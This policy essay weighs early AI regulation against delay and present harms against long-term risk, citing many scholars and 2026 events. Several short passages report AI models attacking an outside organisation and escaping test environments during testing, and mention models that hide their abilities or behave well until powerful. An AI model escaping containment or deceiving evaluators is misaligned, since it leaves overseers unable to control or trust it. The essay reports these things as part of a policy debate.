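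More generally, doing the easier job first works only if there is time to finish both jobs, one after the other, by the deadline. A harder job usually takes longer, so difficulty can be a reason to start it sooner.

In this example, starting with the harder job leaves present oversight unrepaired until the sixth year instead of the second. If two years of overseeing today's companies taught the agency enough to cut its preparation for advanced AI from four years to two, it could do the easier job first and still finish both in four years. People who favour doing the easier job first would need to show that such learning is likely.

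Nobody knows the deadline, *D*. Evans thought that ChatGPT's successors might become dangerous in five years, in fifty years, or never. Waiting is safe only if the deadline is distant, or if governments can prepare much faster than Winter and Bullock expect.

A company's directors and a government's officials are different people, so OpenAI's directors can improve their information about new models while a public agency recruits its own experts. The two jobs compete only if they draw on the same staff, money or political attention.

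### Governments may not be competent either

A better argument for delay is that governments are likely to write bad rules, because they have fewer AI specialists than the companies they would regulate and less access to information about new models. Aram Gavoor, a legal scholar quoted in City Journal, describes a cycle in which "regulators' ambition exceeds administrative capacity" and rules become outdated faster than the technology.

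Winter and Bullock accept much of this. They think governments have been terrible at predicting technological change, and that their regulations are hard to reverse. They also think excessive regulation of nuclear power probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths from air pollution that cheaper nuclear energy could have prevented. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) challenges the idea that rapid technological change requires equally rapid lawmaking.

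However, this argument supports delay only if there is evidence that early rules for new technologies usually do more harm than having no rules, and individual failures are not enough to show that. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, describes several laws that missed their purpose because they relied on badly chosen terms. It uses them to show how such failures happen, so we cannot infer from them how often early rules fail.

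The argument also needs evidence that waiting makes governments more competent, and one of the article's examples suggests that it may not. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer "without authorization". Read literally, it can criminalize breaking a website's terms of service or using an office computer for personal reasons. Prosecutors brought several such cases before the courts settled on a narrower meaning. Today's wording dates largely from 1996. Congress had had decades to learn about computers by then, but it still wrote a law that covered far more than anyone intended.

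A government does not gain expertise just by waiting. An agency with no AI specialists today will still have none in five years unless someone hires them.

Someone has to restrain companies in the meantime, and City Journal proposes that the industry regulate itself. The failure of OpenAI's board, where its argument starts, does not rule this out, because professional codes and industry standards do not depend on one company's directors. But the failure does make self-regulation harder to defend, because the pressures that defeated the board, especially competition and the need for capital, could also weaken standards that companies write for themselves.

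In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) draw a different conclusion from the same weakness. They assume that regulators have limited expertise and information, that people understand the risks poorly, and that developers' incentives do not match the public interest. They recommend that governments first require developers to follow high-level principles, such as a duty to make their systems safe and secure, while regulators and outside experts closely monitor how developers comply. Meanwhile, governments would urgently build regulatory capacity, and the rules would probably become more detailed over time.

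This proposal also assumes, plausibly, that regulators are better at judging a company's safety practices than at writing detailed rules. An inspector who couldn't list every test that future models will need may still notice that a developer never tested for an obvious danger. If that is right, limited expertise affects what kind of rule a government should write but is not a reason to have none. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that principles give companies less certainty than detailed rules and cost more to enforce.

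### Rules for systems that do not exist yet

Even a well-staffed government might not know what to regulate. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) argue in *Mapping AI Policy* that policy is likely to work better the more precisely policymakers can identify a harm and who can best prevent it. For example, biased recruitment software causes discrimination, which the companies that make or use the software can prevent. But experts disagree about how harm from loss of control would happen, and the system that would cause it may not exist yet.

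Jerry Kaplan, who teaches a course on the effects of AI at Stanford, makes a similar objection to a proposed treaty against superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, published in Persuasion, he argues that no clear test separates superintelligent systems from current ones, or research that leads to them from other research. Inspectors could look for large data centres, but those centres also stream films and process shopping orders.

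Kaplan is right that a ban needs a boundary people can check, but the boundary does not have to be perfect. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* gives the example of a 55-mile-per-hour speed limit. Some driving below the limit is dangerous and some above it is safe, but drivers and police can apply it much more easily than an instruction to "drive safely".

Legislators have tried to draw a similar line for AI by regulating models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The Lawfare essay cites these thresholds as an example of premature regulation. The cars on a road change little from year to year, but a new training method could make a small model as dangerous as last year's largest. The lack of knowledge is therefore most serious for rules that depend on a technical measure and are slow to change.

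### The Audio Home Recording Act

Winter and Bullock cite the Audio Home Recording Act, a 1992 American law, as an example of a failed attempt to anticipate technology. In the 1980s people copied music onto cassettes, and each copy of a copy sounded worse than the last. In 1987 Sony introduced Digital Audio Tape, which made perfect copies possible, and record companies feared that people would stop buying music.

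Hull's *The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992* (2002) describes the Act as a compromise between equipment makers, copyright owners, musicians and consumers after nearly twenty years of dispute. Authors Alliance's *I Made You a Mixtape (Secs. 1001–1010)* (2026) explains how it worked. Consumers could copy music for noncommercial use without fear of a lawsuit. In return, manufacturers and importers paid a royalty of 2% of the price of each digital recorder, with a minimum of $1 and a maximum of $8. Every recorder also needed a system that allowed copies of an original but blocked copies of those copies.

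Congress assumed that tape recorders of this kind would soon be common in American homes. The Act applied to devices that could copy a "digital musical recording", but it defined that term to exclude recordings stored on anything that also held computer programs, such as a hard drive.

Digital tape never became popular, and consumers began copying music on their computers instead. The record industry's trade association sued the maker of the Rio, an early MP3 player. A federal appeals court ruled that the Act did not cover the Rio, because the player copied music from a computer's hard drive. The court recognised that this would "effectively eviscerate the Act", since any manufacturer could avoid the rules by passing music through a computer first. The royalty fund held more than $5 million in 2000 but was empty by 2015.

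#### Could Congress have known?

The Act is good evidence that a law can fail when it depends on one technology becoming popular, but weaker evidence that Congress should have waited. Authors Alliance argues that the relevant facts were "well known in 1992". Any device that can process digital data can process digital music, and technologists could have told Congress that the music would not stay on music equipment. If so, Congress could have avoided the mistake by taking better advice.

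*The Governance Misspecification Problem* blames overconfidence that led to poor drafting. If the Act had not excluded music copied through a computer, it might have covered the Rio and later the iPod. Politics may also have contributed. When a law is a bargain between industries, its definitions can reflect what each industry would accept, and better forecasting does not necessarily change that.

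The failure was also fairly harmless, because the Act ended up covering so little that most people copied music much as they would have without it. However, stand-alone CD recorders accepted only special music discs, which cost consumers far more than physically identical computer discs. An AI law that failed in the same way would leave the public about as exposed as it would be with no law, although it might make people feel safer than they are. Opponents of early AI rules would do better to cite laws that covered too much, such as the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

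Laws can also come too late. According to Copyright Clearance Center's *Cloud Content and Storage*, American copyright law did not settle how to treat sound recordings until 1971, about 70 years after the technology appeared.

A flawed early law can also give people something to improve. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to place nuclear weapons in orbit. The Soviet Union then developed missiles that would enter an orbital path but come down before completing a circuit, which the treaty did not forbid. In 1979 it agreed to a ban that covered these missiles too. The fix took twelve years, which would be a very long time in AI, but the negotiators had an existing treaty to build on.

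### Delaying rules or delaying preparation

Regulators can hold off on writing detailed rules and still prepare. A detailed rule might require every developer to run a particular test, by a fixed method, before releasing a model. If new models learn to pass the test while remaining dangerous, developers will spend money on a useless test. Preparation might mean hiring people who can design such tests and giving them secure access to models.

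Uncertainty about future AI justifies caution about detailed rules, but it is a poor reason to delay hiring testers, because their work would help a government learn what to regulate. A shortage of competent officials is also a reason to recruit more of them. Winter and Bullock use the Audio Home Recording Act to argue against anticipatory rules, but they want governments to start building capacity immediately. Kaplan, who considers the fear of superintelligence misguided, still wants governments to prioritize developing "independent expertise to monitor, test, and approve" at least the more powerful systems.

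The general safety duty that Schuett and colleagues propose falls between preparation and detailed rules, because it would bind companies now without telling them exactly what to do. Someone who doubts officials' competence could reasonably object that an inexperienced regulator might apply such a vague duty arbitrarily. The two sides would then disagree about how soon a government should use its powers, but they could still agree that it needs more expertise.

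Someone who opposes preparation itself would have to show that it is likely to be useless or harmful. It would be largely useless if advanced AI were so far away that today's recruits would leave before anyone needed them, or if governments could assemble experts quickly once a danger became obvious. It could be harmful if an agency with staff and powers tried to justify its budget by regulating too early. This last worry is the hardest to dismiss, because no government can guarantee that its successors will leave new powers unused. A legislature that shares it could let the agency test models and demand information, but keep for itself the decision to ban or license models.

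## What is the case for dealing with present harms first?

Some advocates want legislators and researchers to deal with AI's present harms before turning to systems that nobody has built, because people already use AI to discriminate against, deceive and spy on one another. This argument does not depend on how company boards behave.

Many people who want to deal with present harms first accept that long-term risk is real. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, set out the position of AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that investigates automated systems. They take long-term risks "seriously" but object to a debate that treats artificial general intelligence as its only subject. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a July 2023 essay in Noema, wrote that extinction caused by a rogue superintelligence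 was "not an impossibility", and they wanted some research on it to continue. They rejected only the claim, made by leading AI scientists and executives that May, that it should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), expect AI to spread through society much as earlier technologies did. They call catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI that acts against its developer's or user's intentions) by far the most speculative risk they discuss, though they don't claim to know that the risk is zero.

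### Harms with known victims

A present harm gives a regulator something definite to work on. If the police use facial recognition to follow a protester, there is a victim who can complain, a product to examine and an agency to hold responsible. Richards and colleagues add that researchers have already documented many such harms and proposed remedies.

Narayanan and Kapoor use the asteroid YR4 to explain what makes a risk speculative. In early 2025 it had about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either going to hit or not, and further measurements resolved the question. Nuclear war is different, because more observation is unlikely to show that there was never any risk. They group catastrophic misalignment with the asteroid, since research might still show that the true risk is zero.

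They are doubtful mainly because organisations give a system important work only after it has done less important work reliably. Suppose someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible, and it steals them. Its owners would shut it down long before anyone let it run a factory. Richards and colleagues similarly describe "checkpoints" on any path to extinction. AI depends on people to mine metals, make chips and run power stations. It could not do without them until people had automated all of this work, which would take a long time and be hard to miss.

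Both arguments assume that warnings will come early and that people will act on them. The events of 2026 only partly support this. OpenAI's models were still in testing when they attacked Hugging Face that summer, so the company found the problem before releasing them, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But by then the models had reached an outside organisation. Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledge that leading models have shown some deception, which they regard as an engineering problem. A model that behaved well until it had gained enough power would pass the early tests their argument relies on.

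Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about harms that do not yet have victims. They argue that if AI is a normal technology, the catastrophic risks matter far less than job losses, inequality, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press. People and organisations can cause all of these by using AI for their own ends, even if the AI does exactly what they ask.

### Certainty, scale and time

The main reply is that a government should consider how certain a harm is, but also how many people it would affect, whether anyone could reverse it, and how much time is left to prevent it.

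Loi and colleagues distrust the common practice of comparing the scale of harms by multiplying each harm's size by its probability. They associate this method with longtermism, which they define as the idea that the far-future effects of our actions should dominate our decisions. If the calculation includes a virtually infinite number of future people, even a 1% chance of extinction outweighs every present harm. Richards and colleagues compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the possible loss from not believing is infinite.

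However, the case for taking extinction seriously doesn't depend on treating the loss as infinite. About eight billion people are alive today, so a 1% chance of killing all of them amounts to 80 million expected deaths, not counting future generations.

A better objection is that nobody can measure the 1%. Loi and colleagues point out that such figures come from polling experts about something unprecedented, whereas the probability of a coin landing heads comes from repeated trials. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. If the chance is one in ten million, the same calculation gives 800 expected deaths. The calculation can therefore produce almost any ranking, depending on whose estimate is used.

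Reversibility and time are easier to judge. If a biased program denies people benefits, a government can pay them what they are owed and change the rules, although it cannot give back the years they spent in poverty. No later law can undo extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI. And if preparation takes years, a government that waits for certainty may start too late. The certainty of present harm is therefore not enough to decide which should come first, though these points don't prove that long-term risk should.

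Loi and colleagues also make an argument that does not depend on probabilities. On a rights-based view of ethics, a government may not let officials violate one person's basic rights because doing so would benefit others more. It therefore owes something to today's victims of discrimination, whatever the expected value of preventing extinction. This is a good reason never to abandon present victims, but a weaker reason to postpone work on long-term risk, because the people a future disaster might kill have rights too, and many of them are already alive.

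### Limited time, money and attention

Governments pass only so many laws a year, researchers can study only so many problems, and funders have to choose between projects. Richards and colleagues therefore argue that making extinction a global priority would necessarily take resources from work on privacy, bias, cybersecurity and jobs. Attention also spreads, because people look to one another to decide what matters. Richards and colleagues compare the risk of extinction from AI to that of a large asteroid strike, which could also end humanity. Governments spend relatively little on the asteroid risk because climate change and other problems are more pressing.

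Richards and colleagues claim that prioritising existential risk may make it harder to deal with known harms, but that "the converse is not true". If attention is limited, however, a legislator who spends an hour on biased software has an hour less for loss of control. The claim therefore makes sense only if work on present harms also reduces long-term risk. Richards and colleagues think it does. They argue, for example, that the best defence against manipulation by a future superintelligence is to combat the manipulation that scammers carry out with AI today. But if some long-term dangers need specialised work of their own, such as methods for detecting a model that hides its aims, then prioritising present harms can also make those dangers harder to deal with.

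They also warn that rules written for one purpose can interfere with another. Limits on publishing AI models might help prevent an uncontrollable system from emerging, but they could also make AI less transparent and help a few companies dominate the market.

Loi and colleagues argue that money and influence already favour long-term risk. They report that Open Philanthropy, a funder with roots in effective altruism, directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment. Its fellowship programme also placed Max Katz with the US senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich was one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy in 2023 and 2024. The placement shows that people linked to effective altruism had access to an important legislator, but not what Katz advised or whether any bill on present harms was delayed as a result.

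### Do warnings of extinction distract the public?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of the distraction claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 more Americans in June. They balanced each sample for political ideology and gender, and nobody took part twice.

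One group of participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about existential risks from AI. A second group read about immediate risks, a third about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing style would not affect the results.

Participants then rated possible outcomes of AI. "Capability" meant how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, a given problem. "Likelihood" meant the chance of its happening within ten years, and "impact" meant how significant it would be if it happened. The table shows how reading the existential-risk headlines changed these ratings:

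| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted *P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| Capability, existential risks | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability, existential risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability, immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability, immediate risks | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability, immediate risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
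| Likelihood, immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, immediate risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact, immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact, immediate risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A low *P* value means that chance alone would rarely produce a difference this large. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. The adjustment accounts for the many hypotheses that Hoes and Gilardi tested.

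The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential risks, but they don't appear to have distracted people from immediate risks. Six of the table's seven ratings of immediate risks rose rather than fell, although only one increase was clearly larger than chance would explain.

 

The exception is in Study 2, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after adjustment, and the larger Study 3 did not reproduce it. The results therefore do not consistently support the distraction claim, although they do not rule out a small effect. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes stated the finding more cautiously than the paper's title does, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

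In Study 3, people in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. They rated the potential impact of both kinds of harm about equally.

The experiments measured opinions after people read five headlines, which is a much weaker influence than years of news coverage. Participants could also rate every risk highly, whereas a legislature that gives one bill a hearing may have to drop another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but not as an answer to questions about funding, expertise and what regulators attend to.

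### Legislators' time and research money

There is less evidence about institutions, and it is mixed. O'Sullivan (2025) argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that governments increasingly focus their attention and rules on hypothetical systems. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mentioned civil rights, competition and labour, but placed its strongest obligations on developers of very large models. Britain set up a taskforce, now part of its AI Security Institute, whose work centres on extreme risks.

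But the same order covered discrimination and workers' interests, at a time when extinction was most prominent in public debate. Narayanan and Kapoor report that American state legislatures considered 700 AI-related bills in 2024 and passed dozens, so concern about extinction did not stop legislators from working on AI more generally.

Funding for work on present harms also continued. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years. Its 2021 grant to the group was $570,000 over five years. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms. Foundations may have planned these grants before the debate about extinction became prominent, so the grants are weak evidence about the debate's longer-term effects.

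To show that long-term concerns took resources from present ones, critics would need to know what governments and funders would otherwise have done. A donor who cares mainly about extinction might have spent the money on preventing pandemics rather than on reducing bias in software. The claim is more plausible for expertise than for money, because few people understand advanced AI and each can work on only one project at a time. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that safety research concentrates on what models could do and neglects how criminals use them.

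### Who benefits from talk of catastrophe?

In June 2023 the editors of Nature urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". They argued that such talk benefited technology companies and made it harder to regulate the harm their products were causing. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replied by asking why people should not care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them.

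O'Sullivan makes the charge against companies more forcefully. He argues that executives who warn of superintelligence while building it present themselves as "humanity's reluctant guardians", a role that would justify huge investment and little regulation. Meanwhile, the public hears less about warehouse workers whose movements are controlled by algorithms.

Loi and colleagues explain why a company might prefer to discuss extinction. If AI stays under control, the risk never costs the company anything, and if AI escapes control, profits no longer matter. But a finding that its product discriminates can lead to fines and lost customers now.

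Anthropic's share sale is a recent example of how warnings and salesmanship can overlap. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes a report that Anthropic commissioned from the evaluator METR, which appeared about two weeks before the sale. METR estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that AI assistance accounted for 80% of a recent acceleration in Anthropic's progress. AI that speeds up its own development both worries safety researchers and appeals to investors. Anthropic redacted the evidence METR had found most useful, saying it might help competitors.

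A commercial motive is a good reason to demand independent access to the evidence, but it does not show that the estimate is wrong. *The men building AI want us to fear it* (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026) similarly argues that executives' calls to slow AI down may be self-serving, but that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions whether talk of extinction caused the boom in AI investment. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT's success attracted investors, and the resulting race then made people worry about extinction. The paper does accept that executives could distract from present harms when they resist regulation and promote self-regulation.

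The claim that companies lose nothing by focusing on long-term risk has also become harder to defend. OpenAI lost training time to its pauses in 2026 and gave up a planned launch by withholding GPT-6.1 Astra. Critics also used long-term concerns to attack Anthropic on the day it priced its shares. A company can still benefit from talking about extinction in general while opposing a particular law, so its actions on specific bills are better evidence than its speeches.

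### Learning from harms that people can observe

Regulators can tell whether a rule works if they can observe the harm it is meant to prevent. If a law regulates recruitment software, for example, rejected applicants can complain, researchers can measure whether bias has fallen, and legislators can amend the law if it hasn't.

AlgorithmWatch studied the safeguards meant to stop chatbots spreading misinformation about regional elections in Germany and national elections in Switzerland. It found that the safeguards did not effectively recognise and protect regional candidates. Once someone has found a gap like this, engineers can fix it and regulators can test for it in future.

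Loi and colleagues hope that today's decisions will "leave behind institutions capable of facing whatever future arrives". They also describe how neglecting present harms could lead to disaster, because human rights violations weaken democracy, a weakened democracy is worse at coordinating, and a society that cannot coordinate cannot deal with existential threats. They consider this route to collapse about as plausible as misaligned AI, though they don't estimate the likelihood of either.

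However, regulators learn little from experience if they cannot trace a harm to its cause. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast transport with social media. Investigators can often link a crash to a faulty vehicle, and governments have had more than a century to develop safety standards. Researchers still disagree about how much harm social media causes, and regulators have been slow to act.

Some lessons from present harms should carry over to more advanced AI, such as how to obtain information from companies and how to investigate an accident. Other lessons probably won't, since learning to measure bias in recruitment software doesn't teach a regulator how to test whether a model is concealing its abilities. Society also has to survive its mistakes to learn from them, so the argument for learning from present harms first is weakest for the irreversible harms that are people's greatest long-term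 worry.

### Costs now, benefits later

Rules aimed at future risks are politically awkward. If a government blocks a model's release, companies and users lose something immediately, while the benefit, if any, is that a disaster doesn't happen, perhaps years after the politicians responsible have left office.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) describe the drawbacks of such rules in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They are most wary of interventions that act on anticipated harm, restrict people who did not cause it, or bypass normal lawmaking. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger its justification should be.

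They argue mainly against nonproliferation, the attempt to keep powerful AI in few hands. Nuclear nonproliferation has required decades of diplomacy and even military force, although nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. The techniques for building AI are widely known, and models that anyone can download are at most a few months behind the best ones. To stop dangerous capabilities from spreading, a government would therefore have to control which models, and perhaps which research, people could publish.

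They also recall the American government's attempt to restrict encryption software in the 1990s because criminals might use it. The government imposed export controls and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer. Courts and the executive branch eventually rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier argued that it is illegitimate for the state in a liberal democracy to limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They think this principle explains much of the opposition to a proposed AI safety law in California in 2024, some of it from scholars with no financial stake.

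These objections apply mainly to bans and licences. Kapoor and Narayanan consider testing models before release a fairly modest intervention that could give defenders time to prepare. The delay before benefits appear is also a problem for their own alternative, resilience, which means strengthening society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. They call governments' record on it "underwhelming" and note that governments have long underinvested in preventing pandemics. The delay helps explain why politicians neglect prevention, but it isn't a good reason to do so.

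Focusing on present harms may at least be a better way to win public support. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern about AI rises when a message focuses on nearby harms such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. They argue that warnings of extinction have not produced sustained public action. This is useful to campaigners, but public reaction is a poor guide to which risk is greater.

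### How Narayanan and Kapoor's position developed

Narayanan and Kapoor now write less about present harms. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they said they were shifting their focus from AI's present and near-term effects to its medium-term future.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a new research organisation, STABL, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* in November 2026. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly. They also take seriously the possibility of recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research, and plan to measure progress towards it so that society has early warning. They still believe that the pace of human and organisational change will limit how fast AI transforms society, and they want resilience to become central to managing AI's risks.

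Critics doubt that the comparison with earlier technologies holds. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, disputes the original essay's predictions about forecasting and persuasion, and argues that AI may change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology has. If that is right, Narayanan and Kapoor have ranked the risks in the wrong order. But even they did not ask governments to put off preparing for long-term risks until they had dealt with present harms. Their 2025 essay called for more technical expertise in government and for developers of high-stakes systems to disclose more about them, in case their view of AI's future was wrong.

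## Do near-term and long-term concerns compete?

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophe from misaligned AI highly speculative, yet they recommend much the same government preparation as people who fear it. Several writers think this overlap is typical. They argue that most of what governments would do about present harms also helps with later ones, so governments don't have to choose between them. This argument works well for measures that give governments information about what AI companies are doing, but less well when a legislature has time for only one AI law or when a rule that reduces one kind of risk makes another worse.

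### Presentists and futurists

*Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018) divides AI experts into "presentists", who want attention to go to existing and near-term AI, and "futurists", who want it to go to radically transformative AI. Both groups include people who build AI mainly for its intellectual interest and people who want it to benefit society. Baum thinks this difference in attitude matters more than the difference in time frame. A presentist worried about biased sentencing software and a futurist worried about extinction both need colleagues who care how their work affects other people.

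Baum describes three kinds of work that serve both groups. One is changing researchers' professional norms. If computer scientists come to see the social effects of their work as part of the job, they will probably still think so when AI systems are much more powerful. Another kind is technical research on problems that occur at every level of capability. Baum's example is a 2016 paper on preventing unintended harm from AI systems, which its lead author, Dario Amodei, thought equally relevant to present and future AI.

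The third is policy. Lawyers who write about today's AI have to learn how it works, and governments that regulate it need staff with technical backgrounds. Both groups are then better prepared for more advanced systems. Baum concedes that governments will struggle to recruit technical staff while companies pay so much more.

Baum suggests that it will often be best to emphasise near-term AI, because officials and researchers are already interested in it. Norms and careers take years to change, so this plan is sensible if there is plenty of time but poor for a danger that might arrive before those changes happen.

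Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) argue in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* that each side has practical reasons to use the other's work. Policies and collaborations set up now could shape what happens later, so people who worry about the distant future should care about them. People who work on present problems could use the other side's forecasts and contingency plans. For example, an official drafting rules for recruitment software would want to know whether employers will still be buying such software in five years or will have handed recruitment to a general-purpose AI agent.

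### Four differences behind two labels

Prunkl and Whittlestone think the labels themselves cause some of the quarrel, because they combine four separate questions:

- **Capabilities:** Does the problem come from current AI or from much more advanced systems?
- **Impacts:** Are the effects on society immediate or far in the future?
- **Certainty:** Do people understand the problem well, or is it speculative?
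- **Extremity:** Should the largest possible harms take priority over harms of other sizes?

People who sort problems into "near-term" and "long-term" may overlook the lasting effects of current technology. If recruitment software shuts one group out of good jobs for long enough, for example, the resulting inequality could last for generations. The University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* adds that the present harms of algorithmic bias, unemployment and technology companies' growing power could together lock in far more extreme inequality than exists today.

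Confusing these questions also leads people to argue past each other. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni argued that superhuman AI was no threat to humanity, citing a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. He was replying to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose argument did not depend on it arriving soon. According to Prunkl and Whittlestone, the two men actually disagreed about how important and feasible it was to work on the problem at that time.

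Clearer language does not remove the disagreement. Prunkl and Whittlestone accept that working on extreme harms and working on well-understood ones are "somewhat in tension", and suggest that this may be central to the divide. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) trace many of the other disputes to disagreement about how likely AI is to escape human control. People who consider this likely and people who consider the chance negligible will also disagree about how to divide money between the two concerns, and even about whether funding one takes money from the other.

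### Agreeing on a policy for different reasons

Stix and Maas (2021) propose in *Bridging the Gap* that the two sides set this disagreement aside. They borrow from constitutional law the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on a result without agreeing on why it is right. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights came about this way. Such an agreement makes sense when a practical problem is urgent and the underlying argument will not end soon.

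Near-term and long-term concerns can lead people to support the same limits, for example on opaque systems that influence what people believe and do. Someone concerned about the present might support these limits to protect consumers from companies that profit from their personal data, while someone concerned about the distant future might fear that a government will use the same techniques to make its own values permanent.

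Stix and Maas also argue that experts have more influence when they are united. They credit a group of scientists who agreed on concrete goals with preparing the way for the 1972 treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles. They think the field of nanotechnology lost a chance to shape policy because its researchers quarrelled publicly in 2003. These are a few selected cases, and other factors could explain the outcomes.

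A more direct test came in November 2025, when Narayanan and Kapoor wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* for Asterisk with three of the people behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and reaches superintelligence within about a year. The two groups disagree about how soon AI as capable as top human experts might arrive and whether developers could build it without a long period of real-world feedback. But they agreed that the law should require leading developers to disclose their safety measures. They also wanted independent auditors to examine models during and after training, stronger protection for whistleblowers, and more technical expertise in government.

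This is good evidence that people with different forecasts can support the same programme. It is weaker evidence that the programme would get through a legislature, because the essay does not specify which companies the rules would cover, who would pay for the audits, or what else a government should give up to get them.

Stix and Maas acknowledge similar weaknesses in their own proposal. Such an agreement can collapse when AI changes and the parties discover that they wanted different things. It can also cut short a debate that might have led both sides to a better policy. The worst outcome would be an agreement on something as vague as "responsible AI development", which would seem to settle their differences without committing anyone to act.

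### How one measure can serve both

In *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, law professors Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024) argue that the two concerns are mostly complementary. Once a law on present harms exists, legislators can amend it to cover new dangers more easily than they could start again. Fear of catastrophe can also bring in supporters who would not have voted for a law about privacy or discrimination. They also point to red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The same exercise can reveal that a model produces abusive text, that users can easily manipulate it, or that it contains dangerous information.

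How much the two concerns share depends on the measure.

If a law requires companies to report serious AI failures to an agency, the agency must define an incident, protect confidential evidence and employ people who can work out what went wrong. It can use the same powers and staff to investigate a wrongful refusal of benefits or a model that breaks out of its test environment, as some of OpenAI's did in the summer of 2026. But the law must cover near misses, because companies that had to report only injuries and financial losses could stay silent about an escape that caused neither.

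Independent testers need access to the model, a secure place to work and a legal right to publish or report what they find. These needs are much the same whatever they are testing for, but the skills differ more. A tester looking for bias compares how the system treats different groups of people, while one looking for signs that people could later lose control of a model may have to find out whether it is hiding what it can do.

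A broadly drafted whistleblower law can protect both an employee who reveals a falsified bias audit and one who reveals that managers skipped a test for dangerous capabilities, so legislators do not need to predict which problem will arise. By contrast, the anonymous channels that California's Senate Bill 53 requires are for concerns about catastrophic risk, so an employee who discovers discrimination may have to look elsewhere for protection.

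Tokson and colleagues expect that companies liable for crashes caused by their self-driving cars will test AI more carefully in general. But liability helps least with the largest risks. Nobody could sue if everyone died, and because a company cannot pay more than it owns, its directors have no more financial reason to prevent a disaster that costs a hundred times its assets than one that would just bankrupt it.

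Near-term and long-term concerns therefore overlap heavily on information, access and legal powers, but much less on technical standards. For example, an audit showing that a program treats men and women equally is not evidence that a more advanced model will obey an instruction to shut down.

### Where they compete

Tokson and colleagues see "little reason" to think that dealing with one category of risk will get in the way of dealing with another. Ashby, in *Pitting Existential Risks Against Near-Term AI Risks is a False Dichotomy*, likewise wants governments to address both instead of arguing that they have too few resources. People can worry about both at once, and the online experiments described earlier found that reading about extinction did not consistently make them less concerned about present harms. Ashby's demand is fair, but committees have limited hearing time and experts, so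 they still have to decide which bill to take up next.

#### Time in Congress

The US Congress had several rival AI proposals in 2026. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft in June. The FRONTIER Act followed in July. According to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026), it could become the first comprehensive American framework for overseeing the most advanced AI. By September, senators were negotiating another proposal that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, as Stan reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

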